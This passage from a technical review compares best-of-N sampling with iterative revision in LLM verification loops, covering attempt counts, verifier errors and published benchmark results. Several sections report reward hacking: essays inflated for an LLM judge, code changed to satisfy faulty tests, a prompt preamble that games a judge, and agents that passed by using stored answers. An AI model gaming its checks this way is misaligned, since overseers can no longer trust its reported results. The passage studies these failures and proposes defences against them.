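*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured how accuracy changes with the number of answers in best-of-N sampling. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers per problem, and the system returned the one a reward model scored highest. On school mathematics problems (GSM8K), accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and then fell to 71.5 percent at 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. A larger batch is more likely to contain a strange answer that happens to score well, and reward models are least reliable on text unlike their training data.

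Their remedy lowers the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual ones, and the system subtracts its prediction error from the reward model's score. Accuracy on GSM8K then peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent with 512 answers. On the hard reasoning tasks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best, reaching 22.1 percent with 512 answers, compared with 11.0 percent for the combined score. The reward model apparently made the selection worse on those tasks, and the penalty could only partly correct for this.

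A classifier that overrates every text by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so this error does not make quality decline as selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, true quality either moves steadily in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction once. In the familiar case, quality improves up to a point, which the paper calls the hacking threshold, and then declines.

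#### Revising towards a judge

In the best-known experiment on revision, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used the same model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, as both author and judge to improve 23 personal essays from college applications. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Three human annotators scored every version with the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same run.

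With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators scored the original essays similarly. The judge's scores then rose well above the annotators' scores, which levelled off and dropped in the last round. The annotators saw steady improvement only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the annotators' scores rose in the later rounds.

A second copy of the judge, given each essay without the preceding conversation, scored close to the annotators. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. The gap between the judge's scores and the annotators' was clear when the author and judge saw the same history, and larger when they shared three rounds instead of one. It was not statistically significant when they saw different amounts. Shared history apparently led the author and judge to make the same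 errors in applying the rubric.

This is encouraging for loops with an external classifier, because the classifier, like the second judge, scores each text alone. But the second judge's scores were never used to revise the essays. If they had been, the essays might have drifted towards that judge's weaknesses instead. The experiment also used the same model for both roles, so it can't separate the effect of shared history from that of shared blind spots.

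Newer models still have this problem. When *COBALT* (2026) had models revise code using feedback from test cases, some of them wrong, even recent models often changed their code to satisfy the wrong tests. Training on examples with faulty tests reduced this but didn't remove it.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a related failure in a commercial system for reviewing contracts. The system's retry loop revises the prompt behind all future outputs instead of a single output. One revision added an instruction to begin every explanation with a set preamble full of terms that made the judge more likely to pass it. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system got no better at finding faulty clauses.

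#### Which adds more pressure

With a batch of n candidates, selection can make any particular output at most n times as likely as in a single draw. If the model writes a text that exploits the classifier once in 10,000 draws, a batch of four returns it at most four times in 10,000. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the corresponding limit on KL divergence, a measure of how far the returned outputs depart from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n it is at most

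log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.64 for 4 candidates and 5.24 for 512. It grows slowly, so a modest batch can't move far from what the model would have written anyway.

Changing the prompt isn't limited in the way that drawing more candidates is. One line of feedback can turn a text that the model almost never writes into the one it is most likely to write next. Feedback that lists the words behind a label also shows the model what the classifier responds to, whether or not those words matter to a reader. This suggests that detailed feedback can put much more pressure on the model's outputs to satisfy the classifier than a few extra candidates can. A loop that draws several revisions after feedback and keeps the best applies both kinds of pressure.

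The evidence for this argument is limited, because no experiment here compares the two approaches with the same classifier and an independent measure of quality. In the *iFlip* experiments, naming random words worked about as well as naming the influential ones, so OLMo2-7B didn't seem to be exploiting the information in the feedback. Wahi also shows that a text's distance from the model's usual outputs doesn't determine whether the classifier judges it correctly. A classifier may stay accurate on very unusual texts, or it may have a serious weakness on ordinary ones, which will turn up even in a small batch.

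### Deciding and guiding are separate skills

In a revising loop, a check determines when to stop and provides feedback on what to change. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) measured these two functions separately. The task was to edit diagrams written in TikZ, a drawing language, following instructions such as removing the teeth from a picture of a shark. Two models, Gemini-3-flash and the weaker Qwen3-VL-30B, worked on 100 edits with up to five rounds each. Most verifiers were language models that compared the old and new code, the old and new images, or both. Eight people rated the results.

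When the verifiers decided whether to accept an edit, they accepted too many flawed ones. The best verifier accepted 95 percent of the perfect edits (its true accept rate), but only 71 percent of the edits it accepted were perfect (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.815. Every false acceptance ended the loop with a flawed diagram while rounds remained. Precision also depended on the generator, as the ceiling formula predicts. When Gemini checked only the code, its precision was 68 percent on its own edits and 53 percent on Qwen's. Qwen's precision on its own edits was only 28 to 35 percent.

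Two artificial verifiers show how much a verifier contributes by guiding retries and by stopping the loop. One always output that the edit was missing and should be applied, so it gave almost no guidance and never stopped the loop. The other gave only a score, based on how closely the image resembled edits that people had already rated perfect. A deployed system could not use this second verifier, but it shows how much accurate stopping helps.

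Qwen began with 20 to 24 perfect edits and gained most from guidance. It reached 33 to 36 with detailed feedback from Gemini and 28 to 30 with either artificial verifier. Gemini began with about 75 perfect edits. Detailed feedback added only a few more, and the fixed sentence made its results worse because Gemini kept changing diagrams that were already right. Accurate scoring helped Gemini most, raising its total to 85.

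A trained classifier is closer to the score-only verifier, since it can be accurate about when to stop but provide little information on how to improve the output. That suits a strong generator, but a weak one may need a second source of feedback, such as a written critique. Reux and colleagues recommend measuring stopping accuracy and the usefulness of feedback separately, inside the retry loop, because the same verifier can help one generator and hurt another. Their evidence covers one drawing language and two models.

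### Remedies and their evidence

When the same check steers a loop and grades its output, the grades can't reveal false acceptances, so grading needs a second check that the loop never uses. If Stroebl and colleagues had graded programs with the tests that had accepted them, every accepted program would have counted as correct. The readability controller's results have this weakness, because the same check steered and graded it. In the essay experiment, the judge that didn't see the conversation showed that even a copy of the same model can expose inflated scores if it stays outside the loop.

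A second classifier is useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. One trained on the same examples may miss the same faults, much as most of Iyengar's judges accepted the same wrong answers. Engineers also have to keep the second classifier out of every decision, because once they use it to pick prompts or thresholds, the system begins to fit it as well. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality until it matched the reference scores on 80 percent of a 15-item subset, but it matched them on only 52 percent of all 54 items.

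The set of unseen cases must also be large enough. In Wahi's largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on 19 unseen ones, which suggests a real improvement. Most of the other sets held out only four to eight cases, so one case could change the result by 12 to 25 points.

A classifier for one property can't detect damage to the others. Reux and colleagues advise checking both that the requested change is present and that everything else is unchanged, which is also the purpose of the readability controller's fidelity gate. For the film review, a gate could require the rewrite to still state the film's length and praise the camera work.

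One of Wahi's examples shows why such a gate should override the score. An automatic optimiser replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt. A simple check that the reply had the required fields would have caught the problem.

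In the later system, fixed rules can reject a change that the judge has approved, and the judge can't override them. Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 iterations, including a change that cut one pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. This count is limited evidence because it includes the placeholder incident, which Wahi says elsewhere only a human audit caught, and because there is no run without the rules for comparison. Fixed rules also can't detect when a fluent, complete review is misleading.

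Wahi's system also uses cases that no honest answer can pass. The idea came from a faulty test case that was impossible to pass honestly. Some agents had found stored answers and scored 47 out of 47, including on that case, while the same system scored 68 percent without access to the answers. A classifier loop could include a few tasks with contradictory instructions, and any output the classifier accepted for them would be a mistake.

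Only people can say whether a review reads as positive or an essay has improved, but they don't need to read every output. If precision is near 80 percent, labelling 100 randomly chosen accepted outputs estimates it to within about 8 percentage points. It also helps to record the attempt on which each output passed and to label extra outputs that passed late, since Stroebl and colleagues' results suggest that these are the least reliable. People also need to label a sample of rejected outputs, because the true accept rate can't be estimated from accepted outputs alone.

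A small labelled sample can also help choose the settings. Iyengar's SPLIT used 32 labelled candidates per task on half the tasks of each benchmark to choose the number of candidates, the models and the amount of checking for the other half. It came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points somewhere. The sample has to come from the generator that will be used.

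## What measured comparisons of the two strategies show

If every candidate is sampled independently and both strategies return the first one that passes the same verifier, the cost formulas above give them the same success rate for the same number of candidates. An experiment that finds one strategy more successful must have changed something else. Usually only one strategy gives the model its rejected drafts, so most published comparisons are between revising one draft at a time and sampling a batch.

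Which strategy wins may depend on whether the comparison holds the number of candidates, the number of tokens or the waiting time equal. Comparing at equal numbers of candidates favours revision, because the longer prompts it uses are not counted. Comparing at equal tokens removes that advantage, and comparing at equal waiting time favours batches, because revisions have to run one after another. Both loops should also stop under the same rule. Otherwise a loop that stops at the first candidate to pass will look more efficient than a batch that always uses its whole budget, whether or not revision helps.

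We found no study that runs both the one-candidate and several-candidate loops with the same generator and trained classifier and reports success and attempts for each, which would be the ideal comparison. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) reports attempts, but only for a loop that handles one candidate at a time. In that loop, one model writes solutions containing a chosen type of error, and a second model accepts or rejects them. With GPT-5, the average was close to one attempt for most error types, while an older pairing of o3 and GPT-4o often needed several.

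### One trained verifier, chains against batches

The closest evidence is an older experiment in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), in which a PaLM 2 model answered competition mathematics questions. The experiment compared N answers written in sequence, each with earlier answers in its prompt, against N independent answers. In both cases a trained verifier picked the answer to return. Prompting alone did not get useful revisions from models of that time, so the researchers fine-tuned theirs on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one.

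With the same number of answers, the chain of revisions was slightly more accurate. Accuracy rose gradually along the chain, even past the four revisions the model had trained on. But revision also turned about 38 percent of correct answers into wrong ones, so the verifier had to choose from the whole chain instead of returning the last draft. Because neither method stopped early, the experiment compares accuracy at a fixed number of candidates. It doesn't show how many attempts a loop would need before the verifier accepted one.

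The best strategy depended on question difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by how often the model got them right in 2,048 tries. With 128 answers per question, one long chain of revisions did best on easy questions, and a mixture of parallel draws and revisions did best on harder ones. This makes sense if a first draft on an easy question usually needs only a small fix, while a hard question may need a different approach, which a fresh draw is more likely to find.

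Choosing the mixture of revision and resampling for each level of difficulty beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the answers, for example 64 instead of 256. These counts exclude the 2,048 samples per question used to measure difficulty. Estimating difficulty from the verifier's scores instead of the correct answers made the method usable in practice, but it needed just as many samples. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) presents another method for dividing compute between revision and resampling.

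### Feedback against plain retries

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether feedback does more than give the model another try. They gave GPT-4 100 problems in each of four domains and allowed up to 15 rounds per problem. In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names of objects and actions disguised.

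In one version of the loop, GPT-4 judged its own answers. In the others, a program that makes no mistakes checked them and returned only a rejection, the first error, or a list of all errors. These loops kept every earlier attempt in the prompt. A resampling loop used the same program but sent the original prompt each time. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 as judge | Bare rejection | First error | All errors | Resampling, 15 | Resampling, 25 |
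|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | n/a | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

GPT-4 did worse in three of the four domains when it judged its own answers, largely because it rejected correct ones. Its rate of wrong rejections was 21 percent on the Game of 24, 15 percent on Blocksworld, 96 percent on graph colouring and 97 percent on Mystery Blocksworld.

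In a test of 500 graph colourings, GPT-4 accepted 30, of which 5 were correct. That is 17 percent, compared with 24 percent of all 500, so a colouring it had approved was less likely to be correct than one picked at random from the full set.

Bare rejection is the feedback closest to a classifier that returns only a label. GPT-4 solved an average of 36 percent of problems across the four domains with this feedback, the same as with 15 plain resamples. Listing the failed attempts in the prompt apparently didn't help, and it made every prompt longer. Because resampling prompts don't grow, Stechly and colleagues could try 25 samples, which beat every kind of feedback in every domain except Blocksworld.

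They conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. Blocksworld is an exception. With feedback naming the first error, the model solved 87 percent of problems there, 19 points more than with 15 resamples. With 100 problems, that gap is too large to attribute to chance, but most of the other differences are small enough to be noise. The Blocksworld checker identified the exact action that failed and the condition it lacked, but it did the same in Mystery Blocksworld, where the feedback didn't help. A specific message seems to be useful only when the model understands the task well enough to act on it.

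Stechly and colleagues don't report the average number of attempts, but the success rates imply a minimum because every unsolved problem uses all 15 attempts. In Blocksworld, the average is at least 2.8 attempts with first-error feedback and 5.5 with resampling. In the Game of 24, it is at least 9.7 with feedback and 11.1 with resampling, because most problems used all 15 attempts with either method.

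#### When plain retries add almost nothing

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *VIKI-R*, found a much weaker effect of resampling. They had models plan how several robots should share a household or industrial task. Each model had up to six attempts, either with the same prompt or with feedback after each failure. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Attempts allowed | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
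|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18.4 | 12.4 | 31.4 |
| Three, same prompt | 18.7 | 12.4 | 31.6 |
| Six, same prompt | 18.7 | 12.5 | 31.7 |
| Three, with feedback | 20.6 | 13.9 | 33.4 |
| Six, with feedback | 22.3 | 14.8 | 34.7 |

Six attempts by GPT-4o solved 18.7 percent of tasks. If each attempt had had an independent 18.4 percent chance on every task, six would have solved 70 percent, so the model must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and almost never on the rest. A larger batch would also rarely solve the remaining tasks. Feedback, which changed the prompt, fixed only about one in twenty of the failures.

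Feedback hardly reduced the average number of attempts per task. If the loop stops at the first success, these figures imply about 5.1 attempts without feedback and 5.0 with it, because most tasks fail all six times in both cases. The number of attempts per solved task falls from about 27 to 22.

Kang and colleagues label this table as task planning, but it may have measured a different task in the same paper, choosing which robots to use. The one-attempt figures match the three models' scores on that task. On planning, GPT-4o scored 17.5 percent overall and Gemini 16.2. The comparison between plain attempts and attempts with feedback may still hold, but for choosing robots rather than planning.

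### One revision at a time against best-of-N

In *iFlip*, the model always revised its latest draft. Iterative Agent Decoding, the method in *Review, Refine, Repeat* (Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025), instead keeps track of the best and worst candidates so far. Each round, the model is given both and prompted to write one new candidate that improves on the best and avoids the mistakes of the worst. The new candidate replaces the best only if the verifier scores it higher.

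The main test was to turn a rough sketch of a web page into working code. The verifier measured how closely the layout matched the reference page, so it had access to the answer. The table compares average layout scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash at equal numbers of generated pages. A single page scored 17.90 on average.

| Pages generated | Best-of-N | Iterative Agent Decoding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
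| 2 | 21.45 | 24.78 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 24.02 | 25.97 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 25.75 | 26.75 | 1.00 |

Revision needed fewer pages to reach a given score. Two pages written in turn scored higher than the best of four independent ones, and four written in turn scored about the same as the best of six. But the advantage shrank with every increase in the number of pages, so these results don't show that revision would still score higher with a large batch. Written comments from a second model, which could also see the reference page, raised the six-page score to 27.95 but required extra calls.

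Chakraborty and colleagues then lowered the temperature to 0.1 to check that the gain didn't come from random variation. Iterative Agent Decoding still reached about 26, while best-of-N stopped improving at about 21.9. This is good evidence that the feedback has an effect, but it is an unfair comparison of the strategies, because best-of-N depends on differences between samples and a low temperature removes most of them. The advantage of revision shrank when the researchers added noise to the verifier's scores.

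The iterative method also had a higher reported success rate on WebShop, a simulated online store where a model has to find and buy a product that fits a description. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, it succeeded 38.3 percent of the time, compared with 30.3 percent for best-of-3. A model judge decided when the iterative method should continue, while best-of-3 had no judge and chose by agreement among its samples. The 8-point gap therefore combines the effect of revising with the effect of having a verifier. The iterative method scored lower on partial progress, however, at 71 against 74.1.

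### Revising whole batches

A loop can also draw several candidates first and then revise them. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) varied how much of the budget went to each step. The model wrote some initial programs, unit tests checked them, and the model then explained and repaired each failure one or more times. The study compared this with drawing the same total number of programs independently.

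For GPT-4 on APPS, a set of programming problems that includes competition questions, ten initial programs with one repair each did 1.05 times as well as 20 independent programs. Two initial programs with ten repairs each did 0.97 times as well as 22. Generating more initial programs helped every model, but repairing each one more times rarely helped enough to justify the extra attempts. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger first batch is more likely to contain a program close enough to correct for a repair to work.

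Snell and colleagues and Olausson and colleagues both found that on hard problems, mixing independent samples with revisions can do better than sampling alone. Olausson and colleagues found larger gains from repair on harder problems, up to 34 percent for GPT-3.5 on competition questions, but their best settings all combined repair with many independent first drafts. Neither study supports using all the attempts on one long chain of revisions for hard problems.

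The quality of the error explanations limited the gains from repair. When a stronger model wrote the explanations, repair beat independent sampling at every budget. When human programmers replaced GPT-4's explanations with their own, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3 to 52.6 percent.

#### HEART: ten candidates in every round

*HEART* (Pinto, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses feedback with larger batches. The model writes ten answers to a question. If none is correct, the loop picks one at random and asks for ten revisions, using ten prompts with different emotional wording. The prompts alternate between encouraging and critical from round to round, for at most five rounds. On most benchmarks, the verifier compares each answer with the correct one and returns only "correct" or "incorrect".

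Pinto and colleagues present the first round as a best-of-10 baseline. That comparison favors the full loop, which can write 40 more answers, some of which would be correct without any feedback. Their version with neutral prompts, such as "Are you sure?", is a better baseline because it also writes ten candidates per round. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 56.9 percent with the emotional prompts and 46.1 percent with the neutral ones. The emotional version used about 1.4 times as many tokens.

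When the verifier checks outputs against the correct answer, a model can also succeed by guessing repeatedly. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so ten random guesses would include the right answer 94 percent of the time. HEART's score of 90.1 percent on that test, with up to 50 answers per question, therefore shows very little. Stechly and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions for this reason.

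The results on programming are closer to what a deployed loop could achieve, because the loop checked the model's programs with tests the model had written itself. Hidden tests then graded the final program. On hard problems from LiveCodeBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 60.8 percent with emotional prompts and 57.0 percent with neutral ones, a difference of about 13 problems out of 350. The experiment has no version with one candidate per round, so it can't show whether ten candidates are better than one.

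### Counting tokens

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) repeats the comparison of repair and resampling with newer models. Olausson and colleagues had found that repair often failed to beat resampling, particularly for weaker models. In Arimbur's tests, repair improved on the first-draft results of all seven models, including one with eight billion parameters. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds.

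Arimbur compared up to five repair attempts with five independent samples for four of the models, because an improvement over the first draft doesn't show that repair beats resampling. The task was HumanEval, with unit tests as the verifier. The table adds the repair loop's average number of attempts, calculated from how many problems it solved in each round.

| Model | Repair, solved (%) | Repair, average attempts | Repair, tokens | Resampling, solved (%) | Resampling, tokens for five samples |
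|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 2.08 | 195,000 | 79.9 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 1.44 | 112,000 | 90.9 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 1.63 | 155,000 | 86.0 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 1.37 | 102,000 | 92.7 | 223,000 |

Arimbur's conclusion that repair always uses fewer tokens comes from a comparison in which the repair loop stopped at the first program that passed, while resampling always drew all five. For Llama 3.3 70B, each resampled program took about 280 tokens and each repair attempt about 475. If resampling had also stopped at the first pass, and its first drafts had passed as often as the repair loop's, it would have needed at most 1.7 attempts per problem and about 78,000 tokens in total, fewer than the 112,000 for repair. On the same assumptions, resampling would have used at most about 101,000 tokens for each of the other two Llama models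 and 66,000 for Qwen3, again fewer than repair.

The success rates slightly favour repair, which did better than resampling for two models, tied for one and did worse for the smallest. These differences are also uncertain, partly because repair ran at temperature zero and resampling at 0.8. When Arimbur reran Llama 3.3 70B with the same repair prompt, it solved 87.8 percent of problems after two repairs, compared with 90.9 percent in the main run. This 3.1-point difference between runs of the same method is larger than repair's 2.4-point advantage over resampling.

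The newer results still differ from those of 2023, in that repair without any special training now roughly matches resampling at up to five attempts on these short programs. The newer results also fit the earlier finding that weaker models gain more from resampling. Repair can have a much larger advantage when the feedback uses the correct answer, as in the *Seq@K* experiment.

### Waiting time

None of these comparisons holds waiting time equal. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their method must run in sequence, while best-of-N can run in parallel. In their web page test, the best of six independent pages scored 25.75, and four pages written one after another scored 25.97. On a server that can generate six pages at once, the six independent pages would take little longer than one page, and the four sequential pages about as long as four.

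*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measured how long plain resampling takes on short programming tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter coding model, four attempts took 1.35 times as long as one and gave 83 percent of the improvement that 50 attempts would give. Eight attempts took 1.73 times as long as one and gave 93 percent. The paper did not include a revision loop, so its results don't show whether feedback would have gained more in the same time.

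### The comparisons side by side

Attempts in this table are the number of candidates per task. Where a study reports no average, the table shows either the maximum or a minimum calculated from the success rates.

| Study and task | Verifier | Held equal | Success | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues, competition mathematics | Trained verifier | Candidates | Chain narrowly ahead of batch; best mixture depends on difficulty | Same number for both, no early stop |
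| Stechly and colleagues, Blocksworld | Exact program | Maximum attempts | First error 87%, bare rejection 60%, resampling 68% | Averages of at least 2.8, 6.6 and 5.5, out of 15 |
| Stechly and colleagues, graph colouring | Exact program | Maximum attempts | First error 37%, bare rejection 38%, resampling 40% | Averages of at least 9.8, 9.7 and 9.4, out of 15 |
| Kang and colleagues, robot planning, GPT-4o | Plan checker | Maximum attempts | Feedback 22.3%, resampling 18.7% | Averages of about 5.0 and 5.1, out of 6 |
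| Chakraborty and colleagues, web pages from sketches | Similarity to the reference page | Candidates | Layout score 26.75 for revision, 25.75 for best-of-6 | 6 for both |
| Olausson and colleagues, APPS, GPT-4 | Unit tests | Maximum candidates | Relative to independent sampling: 1.05 with ten first drafts, 0.97 with two | Up to 20 and up to 22 |
| Pinto and colleagues, Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct answers | Candidates per round and maximum rounds | Emotional prompts 56.9%, neutral prompts 46.1% | Up to 50 for both |
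| Arimbur, HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B | Unit tests | Maximum attempts | Repair 93.3%, resampling 90.9% | Average of 1.44 for repair, always 5 for resampling |

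## When the model cannot produce a passing output

The formulas for how many attempts resampling takes use one solve rate for every task. Real workloads include both tasks the model usually gets right and tasks it never does, so using their average solve rate can badly overstate how much retrying helps.

In this hypothetical example, two sets of tasks have the same average solve rate, 0.3, and the classifier makes no mistakes. In the even set, every task has a solve rate of 0.3. In the divided set, half the tasks have a solve rate of 0.6 and half have a solve rate of zero. A trial with one candidate per task would solve about 30 percent of the tasks in either set. The table shows the results with a budget of 12 candidates per task.

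| Set of tasks | Candidates per round | Solved (%) | Average candidates per task | Candidates per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 98.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Even | 4 | 98.6 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Divided | 1 | 50.0 | 6.8 | 13.7 |
| Divided | 4 | 50.0 | 8.1 | 16.1 |

No budget can raise the pass rate on the divided set above 50 percent. With one candidate per round, the loop uses an average of 1.7 attempts on a solvable task and all 12 on an impossible one, so 88 percent of its candidates go to impossible tasks. Groups of four add 18 percent to the number of candidates here, compared with 58 percent on the even set, because both strategies use the full budget on impossible tasks. They also cut the average number of rounds from 6.8 to 2.0.

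In the divided set, the attempt limit also affects the average number of candidates per success, which it doesn't do when every task has the same pass rate. Lowering the limit from 12 to 3 reduces that number from 13.7 to 4.9, while the share of tasks solved falls only from 50 to 47 percent.

When tasks differ in p, the chance that one attempt passes, using the average p always overestimates the chance of success within N attempts. That chance, 1 − (1 − p)^N, rises steeply when p is small and flattens as p grows, so raising p on some tasks adds less to the overall success rate than lowering it by the same amount on others removes.

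In an example from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27 percent per try on a 128-problem sample of the MATH benchmark. Based on the measured rate for each problem, ten tries per problem would solve 61 percent of the sample. They would solve 96 percent if all the problems were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of them.

When the model cannot produce a correct output for a task, every candidate is wrong, so a perfect classifier rejects them all and the loop returns nothing. A classifier that accepts 10 percent of wrong candidates would return a wrong output for 72 percent of such tasks within 12 attempts.

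The check itself may also get worse on these tasks. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 15,336 questions and then ranked the reasoning behind its own answers. On questions where correct answers were rarest, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one less than half the time, which is worse than chance. The pattern remained when every set contained two correct and six wrong answers, so having fewer correct answers to judge doesn't fully explain it. But it nearly disappeared for answers from another model, Mimo v2.5, with its reasoning mode switched off. A trained classifier may behave differently, so an engineer should measure its errors on hard tasks separately.

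### When retries can replace a larger model

Retries can close the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one if the weaker model solves the same tasks less reliably, but not if it can't solve some of those tasks at all.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* separates these two cases using Qwen2.5-Coder models of different sizes on four programming benchmarks. The system ran each program on visible tests. Among the programs that passed, it returned the one to which the model had assigned the highest average log probability per token, and this program was then graded on hidden tests. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of tasks solved, and the last two show coverage with 50 programs.

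| Benchmark | 7B, one try | 7B, eight tries | 32B, one try | 32B, eight tries | 7B, coverage | 32B, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 69.6 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 82.5 | 89.4 | 85.3 | 89.0 | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| BigCodeBench | 48.0 | 62.7 | 56.6 | 67.1 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.4 | 27.7 | 27.1 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

With eight tries, the 7B model matched or beat a single try from the 32B model on all four benchmarks. It also used about a quarter of the memory and ran 1.3 to 5.9 times as fast on the server hardware tested. But when both models had eight tries, the 32B model was ahead on three of the four.

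On the first three benchmarks, coverage was nearly the same for both models, so the larger model's advantage was mostly reliability. On LiveCodeBench, which uses competition problems, the larger model also solved problems that the smaller one didn't. Coverage there was 30.3 percent for a 3B model, 37.1 for 7B, 43.4 for 14B and 42.9 for 32B. With eight tries, the 3B model scored 19.8 percent, well below the 32B model's score with one try.

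When the 7B model wrote 500 programs for each LiveCodeBench task, 57 percent of the tasks still had no correct program, compared with about 63 percent when it wrote 50. The two runs used separate sets of candidates, so the comparison is rough, but ten times as many attempts seem to have reduced the share of unsolved tasks by only about six percentage points.

Compressing a model mostly reduced its reliability. Storing the weights of a 27B model with one bit each instead of 16 lowered its single-try accuracy by 2.2 to 8.3 points. The share of problems it solved at least once in 50 tries changed by at most 1.5 points, and two to four tries were enough to match the uncompressed model's single-try accuracy.

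### Where the rejections fall

Counting attempts separately for each kind of task can show where a model struggles. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* does this for a loop in which a model writes deliberate errors. In one version, a prompted judge checked each draft, and the model wrote a new draft from the same prompt after each rejection, with no limit on attempts. The table shows the average number of attempts over 20 questions per error type. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini each judged their own drafts.

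| Requested error | o3, judged by GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless slip | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Knowledge gap | 3.45 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Misconception | 2.00 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Wrong choice of method | 2.10 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Structural blindness | 3.25 | 1.90 | 1.55 |
| All | 2.45 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

Across all the versions of the loop tested, 75 of 2,100 runs needed more than five attempts. The pairing of o3 and GPT-4o accounted for 64 of these, and 50 of the 64 involved knowledge gaps or structural blindness, which means failing to see how the parts of a problem fit together.

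The retries do indicate which error types o3 handles poorly. One of the researchers labelled a single unfiltered draft for each request, and o3 did worst on the same two error types. It succeeded on 5 percent of the requests for knowledge gaps and 60 percent of those for structural blindness.

Comparisons between the models are much less informative, because the judge changed along with the generator. On structural blindness, GPT-5 succeeded in 50 percent of single drafts and GPT-5-mini in 40 percent, both slightly worse than o3. They needed fewer attempts than o3 because their judges were more lenient. GPT-4o accepted only 38 of o3's 100 drafts and rejected 37 of the 62 valid ones, while GPT-5 accepted 92 of its own 100 drafts, including 32 of the 38 invalid ones.

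The average number of attempts can be low even when most final answers fail. For knowledge gaps, GPT-5 needed an average of 1.10 attempts, but only 10 percent of its final answers counted as successes. In many of them, the model claimed not to know instead of committing to a wrong answer, which the judge accepted but the scoring rule didn't count as a success.

When a BERT classifier replaced the judge, o3's average fell to 1.06 attempts. This average is a poor measure of o3's performance, because the classifier accepted 97 percent of o3's invalid drafts. The classifier's training texts had accidentally included the labels it was supposed to predict.

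A larger run with GPT-5 used 180 more questions and allowed five attempts. Each new draft again came from the same prompt.

| Attempts allowed | Drafts accepted so far (%) | Pass rate of the last attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7 | 55 |
| 2 | 68.4 | 30 |
| 3 | 74.1 | 18 |
| 4 | 77.0 | 11 |
| 5 | 78.8 | 8 |

If every task had passed 54.7 percent of the time, 98 percent would have passed within five attempts, but 21 percent still had not. The prompt never changed, so the pass rate fell because the remaining tasks were less likely to pass. This would have been hard to predict from the smaller 20-question trial, where only one of the 100 runs with GPT-5 and this prompt needed more than five attempts.

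### Telling a hard task from an impossible one

After a run of failures, the loop needs an estimate of the solve rate for that particular task. A common approach starts from a *Beta distribution*, which describes how solve rates vary across tasks before any attempt. Its density is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

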